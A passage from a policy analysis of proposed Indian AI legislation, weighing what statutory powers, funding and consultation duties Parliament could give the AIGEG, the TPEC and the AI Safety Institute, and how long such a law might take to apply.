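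Vaishnaw's most important remark may be that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. This could mean a strict law that makes companies pay when their systems cause harm, or it could mean that companies write their own codes of conduct and the government mostly trusts them. Aryan reports that Vaishnaw expects industry to have a large role in carrying out the regulations, which could fit either reading. The government needs to clarify in the consultation paper which he meant.

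*The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Hindustan Times, argued that Indian legislation could help shape AI safety worldwide and set an example for other emerging economies. People in the industry disagree about how far a law should go. The independent testing body that Srinivas Padmanabhuni proposes would need strong powers over developers, whereas Chetan Mangalwedhe would for now apply binding rules only to uses such as hiring and credit. Only an act of Parliament could supply the independent legal mandate that the Internet Freedom Foundation found missing.

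Three members of Parliament have also introduced or listed their own bills on children's safety online. Tewari's bill would make platforms anticipate risks to children and design their services to reduce them. Nadkarni expects none of the three to progress, but Tewari's approach would suit chatbots, whose makers can test for many harms before release.

### What a statute could do for each body

The government has published no provisions on the three bodies. The table therefore shows what Parliament could do, not what MeitY plans.

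| Body | Possible provisions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AIGEG | Legal standing; a duty to consult regulators and publish decisions | MeitY could not close the group by memorandum or ignore regulators when it gives advice |
| TPEC | Published advice, declared interests and an independent chair | The AIGEG and the public could see when experts disagree with MeitY |
| AISI | Power to demand information and access to models; its own funding | It could test a system without the developer's consent |

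The AISI has the most to gain from a law. Suppose several families complained that a companion chatbot had worsened a relative's delusions. The AISI can chat with the public version, but it can't make the company reveal how many similar complaints it has received or what its pre-release tests found. If a law gave the AISI the power to demand that information, backed by fines, it could find out within weeks whether the families' experience was unusual.

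A large foreign company with paying customers in India would probably comply with the AISI's demands for information, but an anonymous developer who posts a model online for free might not. Companies might also become less open with the AISI in ordinary conversation if it had this power. Parliament could reduce that problem by letting a regulator make the demands and share the answers with the AISI, which would remain a technical body.

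The AISI would also need people to read the answers. The budget of its parent safety programme averages about ₹41 million a year. If a skilled tester cost ₹4 million a year, that would pay for ten testers and leave almost nothing for research. Parliament could give the AISI its own budget line or let it charge fees, as SEBI does. A budget line seems the better way to start, since an institute that depends on fees from a few large AI companies could become reluctant to upset them.

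The most useful provision for the AIGEG would be a duty to consult the regulators that are not members. Before advising banks on AI models, for example, it would have to ask the RBI, which would have to reply in writing within a fixed time. The RBI would keep its independence because it could still say no. Legal standing alone would help less. An act that copied the present membership would make it harder to add regulators later, so Parliament should set the group's duties and leave room to change its members.

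The TPEC has little need for a statute, because MeitY could already order it to publish its advice and declare its members' interests. However, a later minister could withdraw that order just as easily.

If the government only amends the Information Technology Act, it will probably leave the new powers with MeitY, which already administers the act. An amendment would be quicker than a separate act and might settle the status of chatbots, but it would do little to make the AISI or the AIGEG more independent. A separate act would give Parliament a more natural opportunity to decide who oversees MeitY's own AI programmes.

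Neither route is likely to change much soon. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and it takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni. If an AI law passed at the end of 2027 and took as long to take full effect, it would fully apply from about September 2031. A new authority can also be slow to start. The Online Gaming Authority of India, which is backed by a recent law, had registered no games by mid-September 2026, Business Standard reports, though it had received 201 complaints about online gaming. The AIGEG, the TPEC and the AISI will therefore probably have to work with their current powers for several years. MeitY could make most of the improvements to the AIGEG and the TPEC without waiting for Parliament.
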